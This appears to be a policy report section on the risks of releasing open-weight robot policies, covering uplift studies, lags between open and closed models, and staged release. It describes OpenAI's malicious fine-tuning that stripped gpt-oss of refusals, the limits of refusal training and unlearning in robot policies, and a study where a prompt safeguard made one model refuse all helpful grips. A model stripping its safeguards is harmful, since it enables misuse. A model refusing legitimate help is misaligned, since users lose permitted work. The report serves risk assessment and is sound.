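Some of the most harmful things a person could make require laboratory work, which takes more than written instructions. An experienced worker can often tell from the look or feel of a material that something has gone wrong, and can keep small mistakes from spoiling later steps. People learn these skills mostly by practice, and without it, someone with correct instructions may still fail or get hurt before they finish.

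*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether advice from AI can make up for missing experience. In this randomized trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

This result fits the view that better advice does not easily overcome a lack of practical skill, but it does not prove it. A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, novices may have struggled to ask the models the right questions, and general models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. More importantly for robot policies, the trial tested only advice. If novices lack skilled movement, a policy that supplied it would address the part of the problem that a chatbot can't.

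Such a policy would weaken premise 4 in a way that none of the other gains would. A joystick lets a novice work from a distance but does not make them more skilled. A script can replace some skill as long as objects are where the script expects them. Robots in pharmaceutical plants, for example, already move vials between fixed positions. A learned policy could in principle do such work with different containers on an ordinary bench.

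In an early result from GR00T 2, a robot in a chemistry experiment succeeded 65% of the time at lining a funnel with filter paper and wetting the paper, which school pupils can do by hand after being shown once. Yi reports that the robot learned the task from human demonstrations alone, without any remotely controlled practice.

A robot that completes each step 65% of the time is far from replacing a trained worker, because it would complete five steps in a row only about 12% of the time and ten steps about 1%. The test also covered only one preparatory step, and its result was visible. A trained worker has to judge whether a step went well when the result is not visible, and decide what to do if it didn't. Anyone able to follow a demonstration of the funnel task would do better by hand than with this robot.

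The closed Helix 02 has shown finer movements. In demonstrations that The Decoder describes, it removed one pill from a medication box, unscrewed a bottle cap and dispensed five millilitres from a syringe, using fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams. Figure calls these results "early". Demonstrations show that a movement is possible, but not how often it works. Rivière and Denain found that Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52% on a set of difficult tasks, including turning a key.

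The more worrying feature of the funnel test is that the robot learned from human demonstrations. If a policy can learn a procedure this way, a skilled person has to perform it only once for many other people's robots to use it. With open weights, someone could fine-tune the policy on recordings of the procedure and share the result. A user would still need the materials and equipment.

Researchers could test fairly directly whether open policies change the assessment by repeating the Hong trial with harmless procedures and giving one group robots that run an open policy. If the novices with robots completed a long procedure much more often than novices working by hand, practical skill would no longer be a dependable barrier. Current robots have a 65% success rate on a single step, so they would probably slow novices down.

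### When other tools get there first

Under the formula for marginal risk, a capability gain matters only if open weights have it before other available tools do.

The objection depends on what counts as available. Helix 2.5 runs on Figure's humanoid, which Rivière and Denain price at $130,000, and Figure has built only a few hundred of the current model. Nobody can download the policy and run it on a cheaper robot. Figure's 56% therefore does not raise the baseline for most would-be misusers, so an open policy that matched it a year later would still give them a new capability.

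Hosted general models are a better example for the objection, because anyone with an account can use them and they already outperform public policies at handling objects on a table. According to Yi, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for the previous version of Fable. Fable 5.2's score is roughly three times the success rate of the best public policy, although Anthropic ran the test itself and may have set it up differently.

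Results are closer on real robots. In 901 RoboColosseum comparisons, a general model and a VLA attempted the same task. The general model got further in 394, the VLA got further in 265, and they tied in the rest. The test ended before Fable 5.2 came out, so the general models' lead has probably grown.

The objection that hosted models can substitute for open policies fails for work without a connection, however good those models become. It is also weak for moving through a building and handling things there, since neither general models nor open policies can yet do this reliably. How much one adds to the other will depend on which improves first.

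Open policies' lag behind closed ones is hard to measure because developers rarely test both on the same robot and task. Estimates based on the available dates vary widely.

| Comparison | Lag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Praxis-1, from announcement to download | about 2 months | measures one company's release schedule |
| Arms after fine-tuning: π0.5, announced in April 2025, still led on two of three robots in October 2026 | up to 18 months | leaves out Praxis-1 and other new open models |
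| Humanoids that walk and handle objects | more than 8 months so far | different robots and tasks |
| Chores in unfamiliar homes, since Helix 2.5 | more than 2 months so far | too recent to be informative |

The 18-month estimate of the lag starts from 22 April 2025, when Physical Intelligence announced *π0.5* (2025) as a model that could work in new settings. If π0.5 was still among the best open policies a year and a half later, open policies were then at a level that at least one developer had reached by April 2025. The true lag would be shorter if a newer open policy, such as Praxis-1, would have beaten π0.5 in the same test.

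Rivière and Denain's review of 10 February 2026 describes Figure's humanoid loading a dishwasher and moving dishes to cabinets. By 28 October, when RoboColosseum's tests ended, no open policy had completed any of the five tasks on the G1 humanoid. Part of the open policies' lag behind Figure's robot may be due to hardware, because the G1 had simple grippers and Figure's robot has hands with fingers.

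The lag could shrink if human video is as useful as recent results suggest. Figure trained its model on four amounts of Index data, each double the last, and the model's error in predicting the robot's next movement fell each time. The results of the three smaller runs predicted the result of the largest almost exactly. Lower prediction error does not guarantee that a robot will finish more chores. Other developers can collect human video too, and Yi reports that NVIDIA has already published 100,000 hours of first-person video.

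A developer that publishes its weights may not be able to match Figure's data collection and spending on computing power unless it is as rich as NVIDIA. Figure says that Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, Figure would collect as much human video as NVIDIA used for GR00T 2 in about eight days. The company has also committed $3.5 billion to computing power, most of which is still to come because deployment begins in the second half of 2027.

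If open policies lag closed ones by several months to a year and a half, closed robots would provide a useful early warning. If Figure's humanoid starts opening unfamiliar doors reliably, open policies will probably do so later, giving developers, robot makers and police some time to prepare. The warning would be much shorter if a developer published the weights of the first policy to reach that level. NVIDIA plans to publish the weights of GR00T 2 within weeks of announcing it.

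## Testing the claim before weights are released

Before releasing the weights, a developer can test whether a new policy adds little danger. One method is an uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without a tool. Another is to have the developer's own engineers make the policy as capable as they can before outsiders do.

### An uplift study on harmless tasks

The closest precedent in robotics is Project Fetch, but it had flaws that a new test should avoid. Ilie and colleagues split only eight people into two teams, one with Claude and one without. One team happened to get the robot dog's standalone controller, while the other had to use a phone app. The organizers gave the team without Claude a hint after it had discarded the easiest way to connect. All the participants normally used Claude daily, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people.

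A study of an open policy could recruit complete beginners, programmers without robotics experience, and robotics engineers. Within each skill level, researchers would randomly give each person one way to control the same type of robot:

- a remote controller with a camera view;
- scripting tools;
- a hosted general model that operates the robot;
- the new open policy, with the code for fine-tuning it.

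Everyone should also have a coding assistant, because people can get one whether or not the developer publishes the weights.

These four groups would show which method works best for whom, but a real misuser can choose among methods or combine them. Two more groups would account for this, one with every existing tool, including the best policy already public, and one with the same tools plus the new policy. The difference between their results is the best estimate of what the release adds.

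The tasks should follow from a stated threat, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends for biology. If the threat is that someone will wreck warehouse stock, participants could move marked foam blocks from a shelf to a bin in a room they have never seen. They could then repeat the task without a wireless link, or in four differently arranged rooms at once. The biology study also suggests adding faults that are hard to diagnose, such as mislabelled samples. For a robot, the equivalent might be a camera nudged out of position overnight.

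Researchers would record success, working hours, money spent, and minutes of human attention per hour of robot work. They should also record how far each failed attempt got. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of paired safe and hazardous tasks, tested two policies on a simulated insertion task. The first succeeded slightly less often than the second (34% vs. 36%) but reached the last stage before completion much more often (62% vs. 46%). Success rates alone would have made the first policy look safer.

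"Uplift" is too vague to be the study's only stated outcome. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the term "uplift study" specifies neither the design nor the quantity being estimated. A precise outcome would be the difference between groups in the share of beginners who finish the task without a link within 40 hours. Participants also need some training with their tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for biological and chemical tests, warns about friction from test interfaces, which could make a useful policy look useless.

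### Which results would support or undermine the claim

Suppose 40% of people succeed with existing tools and 45% succeed when they also have the new policy. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on that five-point difference is about 19 percentage points, so the policy might raise success by as much as 24 points. With 500 in each group, the margin of error falls to about six points and the largest plausible gain to 11.

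A finding of "no significant difference" in a small study is weak support for the claim, so the developer should decide in advance how large a gain it would accept. If the limit is 15 points, only the larger study supports the claim, even though both measured the same five-point gain.

A small study can still undermine the claim. If 5% of beginners using existing tools finish the task without a link, and 50% do so with the new policy, 50 people per group are enough to show a large gain. The claim would also be undermined if the policy let one person supervise ten robots instead of one. The developer should look at each skill level and task separately, since averages can hide large gains.

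A policy's success at harmless tasks predicts its success at harmful ones largely to the extent that the movements are similar. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on safe tasks only, then gave a real arm both safe instructions and matching hazardous ones, using a mannequin and other harmless substitutes. The arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones, so success at moving a harmless object is a fair guide to success at a similar harmful movement.

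Stand-in tasks are less informative when they leave out the physical difficulty. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a biology study in which AI made 57 novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks. The Hong trial, in a real laboratory, found only a modest benefit on intermediate steps. Tests on simulated robots could likewise overstate how much a policy would help with a physical task.

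Even a good physical test can't show how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could reach the target, or how a frightened person would react, so those estimates have to come from other sources.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

An uplift study with ordinary participants may miss what a skilled team could do with the weights. Before OpenAI released its open language model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find the most that such a team could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning.

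The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, with little loss of general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist data and web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using 264 hacking challenges.

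Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one benchmark and did worse on the rest. In outside tests, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity, where no model completed the hardest exercises without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its threshold for high risk, and these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

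The comparison was not quite fair, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them, so the comparison erred on the side of caution. A bigger weakness is that most of the tests were benign substitutes for steps in an attack. The researchers also advised developers to consider absolute risk, because the baseline moves.

Few developers publish tests like this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model reported to have been tested with fine-tuning attacks before release. But in July 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines described a similar study of its own model.

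### An equivalent test for robot policies

Most robot policies have no refusals to remove, so the test would mainly measure how much skill a determined user could add. Engineers could fine-tune the policy on harmless tasks that require the same movements as the harmful ones, using five, 50 and 500 demonstrations, both on a popular robot and on one the policy has never controlled. They would then plot success against recording time and cost, which would show much more than a score for the policy as downloaded.

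Developers should fine-tune the best existing open policies on the same recordings as the new policy. This would show whether the new policy needs fewer demonstrations or just has a better starting score, and it is cheaper than repeating OpenAI's training on several large language models. Developers should also test the new policy under the supervision of a strong general model, since the two can do better together than either can alone.

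Testing how a policy will perform on later hardware is harder. Suppose a policy takes half a second to compute each chunk of actions on today's onboard computer, which is too slow to catch a rolling object. A year after release, a faster chip could remove that delay without any change to the weights. Engineers can estimate the effect now by running the policy on a data-centre chip beside the robot, or in a simulator that pauses while the policy computes. They can also try it on robots with better hands, longer battery life and more cameras than most users can afford. If the dangerous capability appears only on the expensive set-up, the developer can monitor the price of that hardware.

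No test can include every future robot, so the limit for release needs a safety margin. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set more cautious capability limits for open models than for hosted ones, because they can't add controls after release. For example, if a developer would tolerate a 15-point gain from a hosted policy, it might publish weights only if the gain is below five points.

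### Why harmful skill is hard to remove

If a policy fails the test, removing the dangerous skill and publishing the rest is difficult, because the same push from a robot can steady a patient or injure one.

In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) of the University of Colorado Boulder asked three hosted general models to plan the forces for a robot arm touching a person. Half the tasks were helpful, such as massaging a neck or setting a dislocated wrist, and half were harmful. They then added to the prompt a safeguard based on Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In a second experiment, they asked the models how hard to grip.

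| Plans the models provided | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful forces | 53% | 19% |
| Helpful forces | 50% | 39% |
| Harmful grips | 67% | 1.7% |
| Helpful grips | 91% | 45% |

The safeguard reduced harm more than help, but it still blocked half of the helpful grips. This loss varied greatly by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped providing helpful grips altogether, while GPT-4.1 Mini still provided all of them. Xie and colleagues scored only whether a plan contained enough force, and their safeguard was a paragraph of text applied to models that are now old. The study shows how a crude safeguard fails, but it provides little evidence about what careful training could do.

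Training can work better. After Chen and colleagues added examples of refusal to π0's training data, the real arm completed 0.4% of hazardous tasks, down from 39.6%, and its success on safe tasks did not fall. In simulation, most of the remaining failures came from pairs of safe and hazardous tasks that looked almost the same. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), training moderately increased refusals of harmless requests, from 15.3% to 24.7%, in models that locate objects for robots.

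These methods protect ordinary users better than they stop attackers. A policy trained to refuse a movement can still perform it, and someone with the weights can remove the refusals by retraining it, as OpenAI did with its language model gpt-oss.

Removing the skill would be stronger, but nobody can do it reliably. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 130 demonstrations of moving a cup, 30 of which taught a wrong placement that knocked it over. They then tried to remove the effect of those 30 by editing the policies. The best edit restored the robot's success to 18 of 20 attempts, but a test could still detect the unwanted demonstrations as easily as before. None of the edited policies fully matched one retrained without the bad data.

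A policy can store unwanted behaviour in several places. *VLA-Forget* (2026) explains that an edit to the part that interprets images may leave the associated movement intact. Even retraining from scratch without recordings of an attack has limits, because the policy must still learn to grip, lift and push to be useful.

### Choosing how to release

The test results should determine how much access a developer gives.

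| Choice | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | the gain stays below the limit even after fine-tuning | the developer can't reverse it |
| Staged release | the measured gain is small, but real use is uncertain | misusers can wait for the last stage |
| Less capable version | the danger comes from a part the developer can leave out | users may restore the missing skill |
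| Access for vetted users | the danger is substantial, but so is the research value | one leaked copy can spread |
| Delay | a test or defence that could change the decision is coming soon | everyone loses the benefits meanwhile |

A less capable version might control an arm on a table but not a walking humanoid. The developer would need to test this version by fine-tuning it too, because five demonstrations might restore the missing abilities. For vetted users, hosted fine-tuning is safer than sending them the weights, since the developer keeps the only copy.

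Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes staged release for language models. The company asks whether the model is safe and whether those who must defend against misuse are ready. Access can begin with a monitored service, then expand to hosted fine-tuning and vetted defenders. The company would publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. At each step, it wants to choose "the most open option the evidence supports".

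Before releasing the weights of its language model Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and fine-tuned the model to bring out its most dangerous capabilities. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling was easier to customize than those models. Ease of customization matters even more for robots, because a policy with an ordinary score could still add danger if it needs far fewer demonstrations to learn a new task.

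In a staged release of a robot policy, hosted fine-tuning would show how much data people need to adapt the policy to new robots and tasks. This stage could not show what the policy adds when a robot works offline, so the developer would have to test that separately, with vetted partners running the policy on their own robots under contract.

A trial period without observed misuse is also limited evidence. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to publish weights only after a hosted or restricted stage has gone long enough without revealing substantial harm. If three in every 1,000 users were inclined to misuse a policy, a trial with 1,000 users would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them, because $0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$. At the same rate, 100,000 people who later downloaded the weights would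 include 300 misusers. People with bad intentions are also likely to avoid a service that records what they do.

### When waiting is worth its cost

Withholding weights has drawbacks even if the policy turns out to be dangerous. It hinders the outside scrutiny that Palma emphasizes, as well as safety research that Tse and colleagues list as needing access to a model's internal parameters. In robotics, for example, the refusal training in *HazardArena* used π0, and the unlearning study included π0.5. Outside researchers could retrain and inspect both policies because Physical Intelligence had published the weights.

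Publication is permanent, while a developer that waits can still publish later. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that developers should open advanced models only with credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. Righetti and Boulanin put more weight on the damage from closing robotics research indiscriminately. A rule that always favours release or always favours delay would ignore how much developers could learn by waiting.

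*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by using a technology from learning as time passes. Use can spread something harmful irreversibly, while waiting delays the benefits. The paper's mathematical model supports a cap on how fast a technology can expand, which a regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Staged access to a hosted policy suits this approach well, but publishing the weights makes staged access impossible.

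*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about companies that adopt AI. A limited pilot lets a company learn about its own situation before it makes the larger decision, which it can't do by simply waiting. A robot developer that delays release without running tests is in much the same position as a company that only waits.

A rough calculation shows how long a delay can be worthwhile. Let $q$ be the chance that release would do net harm, $d$ the chance that a test would detect this in time, $M$ the size of the harm, and $b$ the expected benefit of each month of availability. Ignoring the cost of the test and false alarms, the longest worthwhile delay in months is

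$$D = \frac{q \times d \times M}{b}$$

The numbers below are invented, with harm and benefit in the same units.

| Situation | $q$ | $d$ | $M$ | $b$ | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New capability, good test | 5% | 60% | 200 | 1 | 6 months |
| New capability, poor test | 5% | 10% | 200 | 1 | 1 month |
| Similar policy already public | 5% | 60% | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 months |
| No test planned | 5% | 0 | 200 | 1 | none |

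A 5% chance of harm justifies a six-month wait in the first case because the harm would be large and the test is good. When a similar policy is already public, release adds less harm but also less benefit, so the longest worthwhile delay shrinks less than the harm does. The same applies if a rival is about to publish an equally capable policy, because waiting would prevent only the harm done before the rival's release.

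A few weeks of fine-tuning tests would probably be enough for a policy that moves blocks slightly better than π0.5. A longer delay makes sense for the first open policy that can work unattended in unfamiliar buildings, as long as the developer uses the time to test it.

Delay can also give defenders time to prepare. Robot makers might start checking who buys their strongest programmable machines, or warehouses might add emergency stops that work without a network. As with a test, the developer should name the defence it is waiting for and set a date to reconsider. Without a date, a six-month delay can become permanent, and outside researchers may never check whether the policy was dangerous.
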